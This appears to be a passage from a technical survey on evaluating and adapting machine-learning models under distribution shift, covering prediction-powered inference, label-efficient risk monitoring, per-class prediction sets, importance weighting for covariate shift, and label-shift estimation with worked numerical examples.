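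estimated error = (average e over labelled cases) + λ · (average g over unlabelled cases − average g over labelled cases)

A weight of 1 gives the plain method, and a weight of 0 ignores the proxy. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes, the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the proxy is biased. The best weight is

λ = Cov(e, g) / ( (1 + n/N) · Var(g) )

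In the example with 100 labels and a very large unlabelled sample, the standard errors in percentage points would be:

| Proxy is right | Labels alone | Plain method | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of the time | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 90% of the time | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 85% of the time | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) derived a rule for planning how many labels to collect. When unlabelled cases are plentiful, the best weight reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the truth and the proxy. For the proxy that is right 96% of the time, ρ² is 0.71, so 100 labels used with the proxy are as informative as roughly 350 used alone. In their simulations, the benefit of adding unlabelled data levelled off at about 10 to 20 unlabelled cases per label.

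They then planned three medical studies, calculating how many labels each would need to detect a stated difference with 80% power. For telling apart two types of pancreatic cell, a proxy based on gene activity reduced the requirement from 785 labels to 306, even with only 500 unlabelled cells. For average blood pressure, a proxy based on age, sex and body measurements reduced it from 187 to 142. For the prevalence of melanoma in a collection where 1.8% of images showed it, the best proxy had an AUC of 0.83 but reduced the requirement only from 1,334 to 1,296. When a condition is this rare, a classifier can rank cases fairly well while most of its high scores belong to healthy people, so ρ² stays very low (below 0.05 here). A team measuring a model that rarely makes mistakes has the same difficulty, because its proxy has to identify those few mistakes precisely.

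A further problem is that the team has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels. *PPI++* promises intervals that always improve on those from labels alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that this is true only for large samples. For normally distributed data, the weighted estimate beats the labels alone only if the correlation between truth and proxy exceeds

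1 / √(n − 2)

This is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100. The formula is a rule of thumb for errors that are either 0 or 1, because they are not normally distributed.

The more serious risk is an interval that is too narrow. When the analyst uses the same labels to choose the weight and compute the interval, the usual formula always gives a narrower interval than labels alone would, even if the estimate is less accurate. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data with a good proxy (a correlation of 0.81). With 20 labels, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the intervals from labels alone.

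Cross-fitting corrects this. The analyst splits the labels in two, uses each half to choose the weight for the other, and averages the two estimates. The result is unbiased, but it requires a better proxy. For normal data, the required correlation rises to 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 100. With only 20 labels and no good reason to trust the proxy, a team should probably just count the errors.

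A single weight may also suit some cases and not others, since a proxy might work very well on clear scans but be useless on blurred ones. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes stratified versions that choose a separate weight for each group of cases. It also suggests using prediction-powered estimates to measure how much a deployed healthcare model has deteriorated.

### Monitoring with a small stream of labels

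Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor, described earlier, raises an alarm when an anytime-valid lower bound on the target error exceeds an upper bound on the source error by more than a tolerance. Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep this rule but use prediction-powered estimates of the error. At each time step t, the team labels a few new cases, leaves others unlabelled, and computes

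error at step t = η · (average g over unlabelled cases) + (average of e − η · g over labelled cases)

The weight η plays the same role as λ. The monitor sets it using only earlier steps (the last 60 in most of the paper's experiments), so the estimate for the current step remains unbiased. The monitor then averages these estimates over all steps so far to get the running risk, and computes its lower bound from that average.

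As before, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' failure probabilities, however bad the proxy is. By contrast, the label-free method of Amoukou and colleagues needs an assumption about how often its error estimator is wrong at the target.

Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to photographs and used a larger network as the proxy. The true error passed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800, while a monitor with no target labels never raised one. In another experiment, a language model began to receive harder questions, and its error passed the limit at step 280. The prediction-powered and labels-only monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively.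 Zhang and colleagues allowed a generous false-alarm probability of 25%, and a lower one would lengthen these delays.

With one label per step, these differences mean 40 and 30 fewer labels. A better proxy helped somewhat more. On the language-model task, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest proxy and step 450 with the strongest. Fixing the weight at 1 delayed the alarm with the weakest proxy to step 528, barely earlier than with labels alone.

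The gains are modest partly because a prediction-powered estimate can fall anywhere between −η and 1 + η, whereas an ordinary error rate lies between 0 and 1. The anytime-valid bound must allow for this wider range, which offsets some of the benefit of lower variance. The method is therefore most attractive when the proxy takes almost no resources to run. The deployed model can serve as its own proxy if the monitor tracks squared error instead of right-or-wrong error. On the photographs, this moved the alarm from about step 790 to step 760.

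### Sensitivity, false positives and AUC

The original method covers averages and regression coefficients, but sensitivity and AUC are neither. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extended it to these measures and to the false-positive rate, the share of healthy people whom the model flags. The analyst computes the measure three times:

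estimate = (measure from true labels) + ω · (measure from predicted labels, all cases − measure from predicted labels, labelled cases)

For sensitivity, the first term is the number of ill patients the model flags divided by the total number of ill patients. For the other two terms, the analyst replaces each true label with a predicted probability of illness. If three flagged patients have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, they count as 1.8 ill patients. The weight ω works like λ. The deployed model's own probabilities can serve as the predicted labels, so the team does not need a second model.

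Zou and colleagues also allow the labelled and unlabelled cases to have different inputs. Let π(x) be the probability that a case with input x has a label. To estimate performance on all the cases together, the analyst weights each labelled case by 1/π(x). To estimate it on the unlabelled cases only, the analyst uses the weight (1 − π(x))/π(x). If one in five older patients has a label, each labelled older patient counts as five patients in the first calculation and four in the second.

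This requires that, given its input, a case's chance of being labelled does not depend on its true label, and that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled. Both conditions hold if the team draws its own sample at the target site and oversamples older patients, because it has set π(x) itself. If the labels come from a source hospital and the unlabelled cases from a target hospital, the first condition is the covariate shift assumption again. A change such as the new sepsis criteria would violate that assumption, and the method would then produce a narrow interval around the wrong number.

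In an example with real data, the team measured how well a wine's density distinguishes red from white. They labelled 20% of the lower-rated wines and 30% of the higher-rated ones, and predicted the colour of every wine from its chemistry.

| Measure | Standard error, labels only | Prediction-powered | If every wine had a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 2.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
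| False-positive rate | 1.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| AUC | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.007 |

The standard errors roughly halved, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the model that predicted the colours had an AUC of 0.996. A hospital with such an accurate model for its diagnoses would have little need to evaluate the old one. The guarantee that predictions do not make the estimate less precise applies only to large samples. The intervals were reliable in simulations with 1,000 labels, but they may not be with 100 labels and only two ill patients.

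### Labels for class-by-class prediction sets

For an ambiguous field, a crop model might return a set of plausible labels, such as "maize or sorghum", called a prediction set. A common requirement is that the set contains the true label 90% of the time, but this average can hide complete failure on one class. When Han and colleagues applied a classifier calibrated on clip art to photographs of the same kinds of object, its sets contained the true label 98% of the time overall but only 19% of the time for the worst class. A stricter requirement applies the 90% target to each class separately.

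The usual way to build such sets is to score how badly each class fits the input and include every class whose score is at or below that class's threshold. For maize, the right threshold is the 90th percentile of the maize score among fields that contain maize at the target site. Han and colleagues' impossibility result (see the first section) means that source labels and unlabelled target inputs cannot determine these thresholds in general. They therefore also worked out how many target labels are enough.

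For K classes and thresholds accurate to within ε, with a fixed level of confidence, the total number of labels has to grow in proportion to

K · log K / ε²

No method that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Halving the allowed error quadruples the number of labels needed. Doubling the number of classes slightly more than doubles it, because the thresholds for all classes have to be right at the same time.

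The method also needs a minimum number of labels per class to set a useful threshold. With m labelled maize fields, the chance that all m scores fall below the true 90th percentile is 0.9ᵐ, in which case even the highest score is too low a threshold. To be 95% confident about every class simultaneously, Han and colleagues require 0.9ᵐ to be at most 0.05/(2K), where K is the number of classes. That means 57 labels per class for 10 crops, and 74 per class (4,440 in total) for 60. If a class has fewer labels, the method includes it in every set, which is safe but uninformative.

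The sets are still large when the number of labels is just above the minimum. On a task with 60 types of human action, filmed with new people, the minimum was 74 labels per class. With 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from using the 90th percentile of the labelled scores as the threshold, and with 149 they were still 2.3 times as large. The percentile method offers no joint guarantee, and it also needs a fair number of labels. With 19 target labels per class, its sets contained the true label 76% of the time in the worst tenth of classes, compared with 79% for thresholds from the source data. It did better than the source thresholds only once there were about 42 labels per class.

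These counts assume that the team can collect a chosen number of cases from each class, but the team usually has to visit a field to learn its crop. To find 57 fields of a crop grown in 2% of fields, surveyors would have to visit about 2,850 fields at random. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues drew enough labels in total to give each class the 91 it needed if all classes were equally common. When the most common class was ten times as common as the rarest, 59% of the classes had too few labels for a useful threshold.

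## Reweighting training data to match the target site

When target labels are too expensive to collect, an analyst can sometimes make better use of the labelled source cases by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that are more common at the target site, as the WATCH monitor does. This importance weighting corrects only for covariate shift, and it can reduce the effective sample size from thousands of labelled cases to a few dozen.

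### Why weighting works

Let L(x, y) be the model's loss on a case, for example 1 if its prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. The model's error at the target is the average loss there, summed over all possible inputs and labels:

target error = Σ p_target(x) · p(y | x) · L(x, y)

Multiplying and dividing by p_source(x) gives

target error = Σ p_source(x) · p(y | x) · w(x) · L(x, y), with w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

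The second line is the average of w(x) · L(x, y) at the source, so the analyst can estimate it from labelled source cases. The reweighting requires p(y | x) to be the same at both sites (the covariate shift assumption). It also requires source data wherever the target has data, because otherwise the ratio would divide by zero.

In the earlier example, the model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. Older patients make up 20% of the source and 80% of the target. Each older source patient gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each younger one a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 20% = 17%, which is the true error at the target. Without weights, the estimate would be 8%.

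An analyst can use the weights to estimate the existing model's target error, as above, from source cases that the model was not trained on. Developers can also retrain the model by minimising the weighted loss, so that it fits best where the target has most of its cases. The error estimate needs the weights whenever the error rate varies with the input, but retraining needs them only if the model has to trade accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others.

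### Estimating the weights

The usual methods directly estimate the ratio of the two sites' input distributions, using unlabelled cases from both sites. Estimating each distribution separately and then dividing would take a lot of data when there are many features, and dividing by a small estimated probability would magnify any error in it.

Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make the source sample resemble the target sample under a similarity score k, like the one in the MMD test. The true weights satisfy an equation that Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) use in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. For every possible case z,

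average of w(x) · k(z, x) at the source = average of k(z, x) at the target

With finite samples the two sides never match exactly, so the analyst minimises the gap between them.

KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, treats w(x) · p_source(x) as a model of the target distribution and fits it by maximum likelihood. It looks for the function w that makes

average of log w(x) over target cases

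as large as possible, while the average of w over source cases stays at 1. Without that condition, the analyst could increase the result indefinitely by multiplying every weight by a larger number.

Least-squares fitting minimises the average squared difference between the estimated weight and the true one. The true weight is unknown, but after expanding the square, the only term that involves both weights is an average of w(x) · p_target(x)/p_source(x) at the source. That is simply the average of w at the target. The analyst can therefore minimise

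½ · (average of w(x)² over source cases) − (average of w(x) over target cases)

The fourth method trains a classifier to tell source cases from target cases, as in the classifier two-sample test. If c(x) is its estimated probability that a case comes from the target, then

w(x) = (n_source / n_target) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

The first factor corrects for unequal sample sizes. With 10,000 source cases and 1,000 target cases, a source case with c(x) = 20% gets a weight of 10 × 0.2/0.8 = 2.5. The classifier's probabilities have to be well calibrated, because an overconfident classifier gives weights that are too extreme.

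Two checks on the weights need no labels. The weights should average about 1 over the source cases, and the weighted source averages of age, rainfall or any other feature should match the target averages. Passing both does not show that the weights are right. In *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, Enabe and Provasi (2026) trained a neural network by least squares on simulated data where they knew the true weights. The network passed both checks, but its weights had a root-mean-square error of 0.127, above the limit of 0.05 they had set in advance. Building the checks into the training as constraints reduced the error to 0.080.

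Errors in the weights cause bias that a larger source sample does not remove. If the estimated weights differ from the true ones by 0.1 on average, the bias in an estimated error rate can be up to 10 percentage points.

### How much data is left

A few heavily weighted cases can dominate a weighted average. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

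effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In the age example, 800 of the 1,000 source patients have a weight of 0.25 and the other 200 have a weight of 4. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 3,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308.

The loss grows quickly with the size of the shift. Suppose the input is a single feature that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 at both sites, and the two means differ by d. The weight is then w(x) = exp(dx − d²/2), and the average of w² at the source is exp(d²). Since the weights themselves average 1, n source cases have an effective sample size of

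n · exp(−d²)

Of 10,000 labelled source cases, the equivalent of 3,679 remain at d = 1 and only 183 at d = 2.

Small shifts in many features are just as damaging. If the features are independent, each case's weight is the product of one ratio per feature, and the average squared weight is the product of the average squared ratios. A shift of half a standard deviation in one feature reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to 7,788. The same shift in each of 20 independent features reduces it to 10,000 · exp(−20 × 0.25), or 67. For a model that is right 85% of the time, the accuracy estimate would then have a margin of error of nearly 9 points. A team could get the same precision by labelling 67 random cases at the target site, and those labels would remain valid even if p(y | x) had changed.

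*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same multiplication over time in sequential data. If each step independently retained 90% of the effective sample size, 20 steps would retain 12%. Successive satellite readings of a field are not independent, so the loss there may be smaller, but weighting whole seasons of readings carries a similar risk.

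The effective sample size computed from a sample is often too high. At d = 2, half of the average squared weight comes from source cases more than 4 standard deviations above the source mean. A sample of 10,000 has a 73% chance of containing no such case, so the calculation usually misses the largest weights. Estimating the weights can inflate the result further. In Enabe and Provasi's simulations with 10,000 cases from each site, the network underestimated the largest weights. The learned weights gave an effective sample size of 14.2% of the source sample at d = 1.5, where the true figure is 10.5%, and 4.3% at d = 2, where the true figure is 1.8%.

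A high effective sample size can also mean that the method has missed the shift. Enabe and Provasi ran KLIEP and a least-squares method at their default settings on six real shifts in tabular data. The effective sample size was about 97% in every case, because both methods gave nearly the same weight to every training example. A source-versus-target classifier on the same data gave effective sample sizes between 9% and 28%.

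Reweighting cannot make up for kinds of cases that are missing from the source data. If 10% of target patients belong to a group that the source hospital never saw, and the weighted error on the other 90% is 8%, the overall error could be anywhere from 7.2% to 17.2%. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting such bounds or restricting the question to the part of the target population that the source covers.

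### Clipping and flattening

Clipping puts a ceiling on the weights, so that any weight above a chosen limit is reduced to that limit. Flattening, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, raises every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. An exponent of 0 means no weighting, and an exponent of 1 means full weighting. Both methods increase the effective sample size by allowing some bias. The age example shows the tradeoff, with the weighted error divided by the sum of the weights because the altered weights no longer average 1:

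| Method | Weight, younger | Weight, older | Effective sample size | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Flattened, λ = ½ | 0.5 | 2 | 640 | 12.5% |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 424 | 15% |
| Full weighting | 0.25 | 4 | 308 | 17% (correct) |

For the bell curves, flattening changes the effective sample size to n · exp(−λ²d²). With d = 2 and λ = ½, it rises from 183 to 3,679. But the flattened weights make the source resemble a population whose mean has moved by λd, which here is only half the distance to the target. An error estimate based on these weights applies to that intermediate population rather than the target.

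This bias matters less in retraining, where the aim is a good model and a partial correction may be enough. However, λ is hard to choose. One method is importance-weighted cross-validation, which trains a model for each of several values of λ and compares the models on held-out source cases. Those comparisons use the full weights, so they are unreliable when the effective sample size is small.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) avoids choosing a single exponent by fitting the same linear model with 11 exponents, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and averaging the coefficients. A two-term formula sets each model's share of the average. The first term measures how far the averaged predictions at the target are from those of the fully weighted model, which has little bias. The second penalizes random error that the average shares with the fully weighted model.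 A larger penalty moves the average towards the unweighted model.

They tested this on US birth records, predicting birth weight from 20 characteristics of the mother, pregnancy and child. The labelled source cases were births in 2016 and the target was births in 2024. In each of 1,000 runs, they measured how much each method's average squared error exceeded that of the best method in the run. The table gives the mean excess in thousandths of a squared kilogram:

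| Method | 50 labelled births | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 11.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Full weighting | 14.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Weights clipped at the 90th percentile | 14.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| One exponent, chosen by cross-validation | 11.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Average over 11 exponents | 10.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, and clipping hardly helped. Averaging did best at every size, but the differences are tiny. The best and worst methods in the table are never more than 4 thousandths of a squared kilogram apart, while the variance of birth weights is roughly 250 thousandths (a standard deviation of about half a kilogram). With samples this small, a team would lose little by leaving these data unweighted.

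Liu and colleagues address weights that have no upper limit. They first compare the target with a mixture of the two sites, in which a share α of the cases comes from the target. The resulting ratio is

φ(x) = w(x) / (α · w(x) + 1 − α)

and it can never exceed 1/α, which makes it easier to estimate. They then cap the estimate just below 1/α and convert it back into an ordinary weight:

w(x) = (1 − α) · φ(x) / (1 − α · φ(x))

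The cap is necessary because small errors in φ near its limit cause large errors in the converted weight. With α = ½, a true weight of 100 corresponds to φ = 1.98. An estimate of φ that is 0.01 too low gives a converted weight of 66.

Liu and colleagues prove that the weights, and a regression model trained with them, approach the truth at nearly the best possible rate as the samples grow. The proof allows weights with no upper limit, provided that the average of the weights raised to some power above 2 is finite, and it requires many more unlabelled cases as the labelled sample grows. Unlimited weights do not always make the effective sample very small. In one of their examples, the source is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the weight −log(x) grows without limit near 0, but the average squared weight is only 2, so the effective sample size is half the actual one. An analyst cannot use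 the theorems to determine whether 10,000 cases from a particular hospital are enough.

### Weighting fewer features

Weighting on features that differ between sites but do not affect the label makes the estimate noisier without correcting anything. If only 2 of the 20 shifted features in the earlier example affect the label, weights based on those two leave an effective sample size of 10,000 · exp(−2 × 0.25), or 6,065 cases, instead of 67.

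The features the analyst keeps must contain all the information in the input that is relevant to the label. Suppose age and smoking both affect a disease, but the analyst weights only by age. If smoking is more common at the target, patients of the same age have different risks at the two sites, and the covariate shift assumption fails for the reduced set of features.

In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network on source labels to find a small set of features. A classifier then estimates the weights from these features, and a predictor trains on the weighted cases. When the features keep all the relevant information, the weight for a given set of feature values is the average of the original weights over all source cases with those values. This averaging makes the weights vary less without changing the target error.

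They also calculated how much irrelevant features increase error in a simple model. Each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the source, and its density at the target slopes by an amount τ between −1 and 1. In large samples, each irrelevant feature multiplies the extra error from limited data by 1 + τ²/3. One feature with τ = 0.9 adds 27%. Ten such features multiply the extra error by about 11, so a team would need about 11 times as many labelled cases to compensate.

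Jiao and colleagues compared three ways of training on the learned features. Circle and Moon are artificial datasets, Office-Caltech consists of photographs of objects, and the other three are public tables. The figures are accuracy at the target:

| Dataset | No weights | Weights from all inputs | Weights from learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 95.2% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Moon | 84.8% | 81.6% | 91.1% |
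| Blood | 63.0% | 66.0% | 74.4% |
| Breast cancer | 90.6% | 90.6% | 92.2% |
| Haberman | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Office-Caltech | 66.7% | 67.2% | 68.9% |

Weights computed from all the inputs helped on three datasets, made no difference on two and hurt on one, whereas weights computed from the learned features helped on all six. Some of the gains may be very small. The Haberman accuracies, for example, are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests a test set of about 30 cases and an advantage of one case. The experiments also used flattened weights, while the theory assumes unflattened ones.

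The advantage mostly disappeared when the network started from features pretrained on a large public image collection, as many teams' networks now do. Jiao and colleagues trained on three of the four Office-Caltech image sources at a time and tested on the remaining one. On three of the four tests, latent-space weighting was less accurate than all ten alternatives, including unweighted training, which scored 95.8%, 87.5% and 100% compared with 85.9%, 76.9% and 83.4% for latent-space weighting. On the fourth, latent-space weighting scored 100% and unweighted training 91.5%. A team with good pretrained features should probably try unweighted training first.

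### A better model with an unreliable error estimate

Enabe and Provasi tested both uses of the weights by predicting people's income class from US census data. They trained networks on data from 99,000 to 196,000 people in one state and applied them to another. They also used the weighted source error to calculate an upper limit on the target error, meant to hold at least 95% of the time. The table shows how much weighting reduced the target error relative to unweighted training, how far the share of positive labels differed between the states, and how often the limit held in ten runs.

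| Source and target | Reduction in error | Difference in share of positives | Limit held |
|---|---|---|---|
| California to South Dakota | 5.9% | 14 points | 30% |
| Texas to Wyoming | 2.8% | almost none | 100% |
| New York to Vermont | 2.6% | almost none | 100% |
| California to New York | 1.4% | almost none | 100% |
| Florida to Alaska | −1.9% to −5.9% | 6 points | 40% |

The gains from retraining are modest. The largest would reduce an unweighted model's error from 20% to about 18.8%. That gain came in South Dakota, where the limit on the error failed in seven runs out of ten. Weighting can therefore improve a model even at a site where the weighted error estimate is badly wrong.

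A sixth shift came from a Portuguese bank's marketing records from 2008 to 2010, in which the share of customers who accepted an offer rose from 8.7% to 50.6%. The limit failed in every run on this shift.

Enabe and Provasi conclude that the limit failed because the class proportions had changed, which violated the covariate shift assumption. The pattern fits this explanation but does not prove it, because a different mix of inputs can change the class proportions while p(y | x) stays the same, as in the covariate-shift column of the diagnostic-test example. Enabe and Provasi also clipped the weights at 5, which could have biased the estimates. An analyst without target labels would not have known which of the limits had failed.

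A few target labels make it possible to weight by input and label together, using w(x, y) = p_target(x, y) / p_source(x, y). The derivation at the start of this section then works without assuming that p(y | x) is unchanged. In *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) estimate these joint weights without individual labels. Their method needs two groups of cases at each site with different, known shares of positives, such as patients from two wards with different known rates of infection. The groups at the target site can be small. The method then trains on the weighted source cases and the target cases together. If the stated shares are wrong, the weights will be wrong too.

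### When weighting makes little difference to training

Weighting improves a model that is too simple to fit the true relation everywhere. Suppose y = x² and the model can only fit a straight line. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The best line for the whole source range has an average squared error of 0.089 at the target. If source cases below 1 get a weight of 0 and the rest get a weight of 2, the best line's target error falls to 0.0056, one-sixteenth as large.

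If the model can fit a curve of the form y = ax² + bx + c, the same curve is correct at both sites, so weighting would only discard half the data. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally for linear regression that when the model has the right form, ordinary unweighted fitting has the lowest expected target error of any exponent or average across exponents. When the model had the wrong form, little or no weighting worked best in their simulations with small, noisy samples, and stronger weighting worked better as the noise decreased.

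Reweighting may also have little lasting effect on large neural networks, because they can often fit every training label. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights changed the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks with identical class weights and different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The first figure was raised by using a majority vote of nine networks for each of the 17 models, but the weights clearly had little effect by the end of training. Their effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language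 model to recognise paraphrases.

The likely reason comes from theory about simpler, linear networks. Once a network classifies every training case correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by making its scores larger. As the scores grow, the boundary between the classes moves towards the one that leaves the widest gap between them. That boundary depends on where the training cases lie, not on how heavily each one is weighted in the loss.

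An L2 penalty, which discourages large network parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, and so did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. With an L2 penalty, the strength of the correction is hard to control because it depends on the size of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the difference between the sites.

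The experiments used class weights, so they are only indirect evidence about input-based weights. Later work has mostly explained the finding rather than overturned it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains mathematically why the effect of weighting fades when a network can separate its training data. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), theory suggests that weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found a strong early effect that later disappeared. The gains in the census experiments do not contradict this, because people with identical recorded characteristics can have different incomes, so a network cannot fit all of their labels.

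A team can still use weights to evaluate a network that fits every training label, because evaluation leaves the network unchanged. The team can train several versions without weights, or save copies at different stages of training, and choose the one with the lowest weighted error on held-out source cases. This choice is reliable only if the shift is covariate shift, the weights are accurate and the effective sample is large enough to tell the versions apart. With an effective sample of 183, the margin of error on an accuracy of 85% is about 5 percentage points, so small differences between versions could easily be due to chance.

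## Correcting for changed class proportions

Importance weighting for covariate shift needs a weight for every possible input. Under label shift, only the class proportions change, so one weight per class is enough:

w(y) = p_target(y) / p_source(y)

Correcting for changed class proportions takes one weight per class, so a model that separates ill patients from healthy ones needs only two, even if its inputs are X-rays with thousands of pixels. In the diagnostic-test example, where prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for ill people and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for healthy ones. They reduce 1,000 source cases to an effective sample size of about 610, however many features each case has, whereas weighting for modest shifts in 20 features reduced 10,000 cases to an effective sample size of 67.

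The difficulty is finding the target site's class proportions. An outside source such as crop statistics may supply them. Otherwise the analyst has to estimate them from the model's predictions.

### Solving for the weights

Counting predictions is not enough, because the diagnostic test is positive for 27% of people at the target when only 10% are ill. Black-box shift estimation, the method that Lipton and colleagues proposed, corrects the count using the model's error rates. For each predicted class i,

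share of target cases predicted i = Σ over true classes j of (rate at which the model predicts i for class j) · p_target(j)

If only the class proportions have changed, the model confuses the classes at the same rates as before, so the analyst can measure those rates on held-out source cases. Since p_target(j) is w(j) · p_source(j), the equation becomes

share of target cases predicted i = Σ over j of (share of source cases with true class j and predicted class i) · w(j)

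There is one such equation for each class, so K equations determine K weights. For the diagnostic test they are

0.45 · w(ill) + 0.10 · w(healthy) = 0.27

0.05 · w(ill) + 0.40 · w(healthy) = 0.73

and the solution is 0.2 and 1.8. The model can be biased or badly calibrated, but its confusion matrix has to be invertible. If a crop model predicts "maize" equally often for maize and sorghum, and likewise for every other class, the equations cannot separate the two crops. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes, or using the model's average probabilities instead of its predicted classes, since the probabilities may still differ slightly between the two.

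The prevalence estimate is less precise than the positive rate it comes from. With 200 unlabelled cases, the positive rate has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. Dividing by 0.7, the gap between the test's positive rates in ill and healthy people, gives a standard error of 4.5 points for the prevalence, and a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 19%. Labelling about 45 randomly chosen cases would give an equally precise estimate without assuming label shift. With a worse test, positive for 60% of ill people and 40% of healthy ones, the standard error from the 200 unlabelled cases would be 17 points.

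Sampling error can make a weight negative. If 18% of the 200 people tested positive, the estimated prevalence would be (0.18 − 0.2)/0.7, or about −3%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, because training with a negative weight would reward the model for misclassifying that class. However, a clearly negative estimate from a large sample is evidence against label shift, which an analyst will miss if they see only the zero.

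### Rescaling the predictions

With the weights, an analyst can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. By Bayes' rule,

p_target(i | x) = w(i) · p_source(i | x) / Σ over j of w(j) · p_source(j | x)

After a positive result, the source probabilities are 82% for ill and 18% for healthy. Multiplying them by 0.2 and 1.8 gives 0.164 and 0.327, so the corrected probability of illness is 0.164/(0.164 + 0.327), or 33%. After a negative result, the correction lowers the probability of illness from 11% to 1.4%.

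With two classes, this correction multiplies every patient's odds of illness by the same number, here 0.2/1.8 = 1/9. The ranking of patients and the AUC therefore stay the same, but the best decisions may change. No patient's corrected probability of illness is above 50%, so the most accurate rule is to call everyone healthy. That rule is wrong for 10% of patients, compared with 19% for the original rule, but it misses everyone who is ill.

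A clinic should therefore consider how bad each kind of error is. If missing an ill person is k times as bad as treating a healthy one, treatment is the better choice when the probability of illness exceeds 1/(1 + k). Treating people who test positive is worthwhile if k is above 2, and treating those who test negative only if k is above 72. A clinic that considers a missed illness ten times as bad as an unnecessary treatment should keep treating everyone who tests positive.

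Lipton and colleagues used the weights to retrain the model instead. Byrd and Lipton found that class weights have little lasting effect on large neural networks, so rescaling is usually better for these networks.

### The expectation-maximisation method

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published another way to estimate the class proportions in 2002. It uses the model's probabilities rather than its confusion matrix. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, set out the steps:

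1. Start by assuming that the target has the source's class proportions.
2. Rescale the probabilities for every target case with the formula above, using the current proportions.
3. Average the rescaled probabilities over all target cases. The averages are the new class proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proportions stop changing.

For the diagnostic test, the estimated prevalence falls from 50% to 30%, 22%, 17% and 15% in the first four rounds. After ten rounds it is 10.8%, and it keeps falling towards 10%. The first round gives the covariate-shift answer of 30% because the weights are all still 1.

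Each round makes the observed target inputs more probable under the estimated proportions, and the final result is the maximum likelihood estimate. Alexandari and colleagues proved that the likelihood is concave, so the method cannot get stuck on a lower peak.

The two methods agree on the diagnostic test because it has only two possible outputs. When a model gives finely graded probabilities, expectation-maximisation (EM) can use the extra information, but the basic black-box method counts every "wheat" prediction the same, whether the model is 51% or 99% confident. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, attribute the black-box method's larger errors to this loss of information. They also prove that EM's estimates approach the true proportions as the samples grow if the model is calibrated and its classes satisfy the same invertibility condition.

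### Why calibration matters

Suppose the diagnostic test reports a 95% probability of illness after a positive result and 5% after a negative one, instead of the correct 82% and 11%. EM would treat these as the results of a much better test and estimate a prevalence of 24% instead of 10%. Black-box estimation would still give 10%, because it measures the test's actual error rates.

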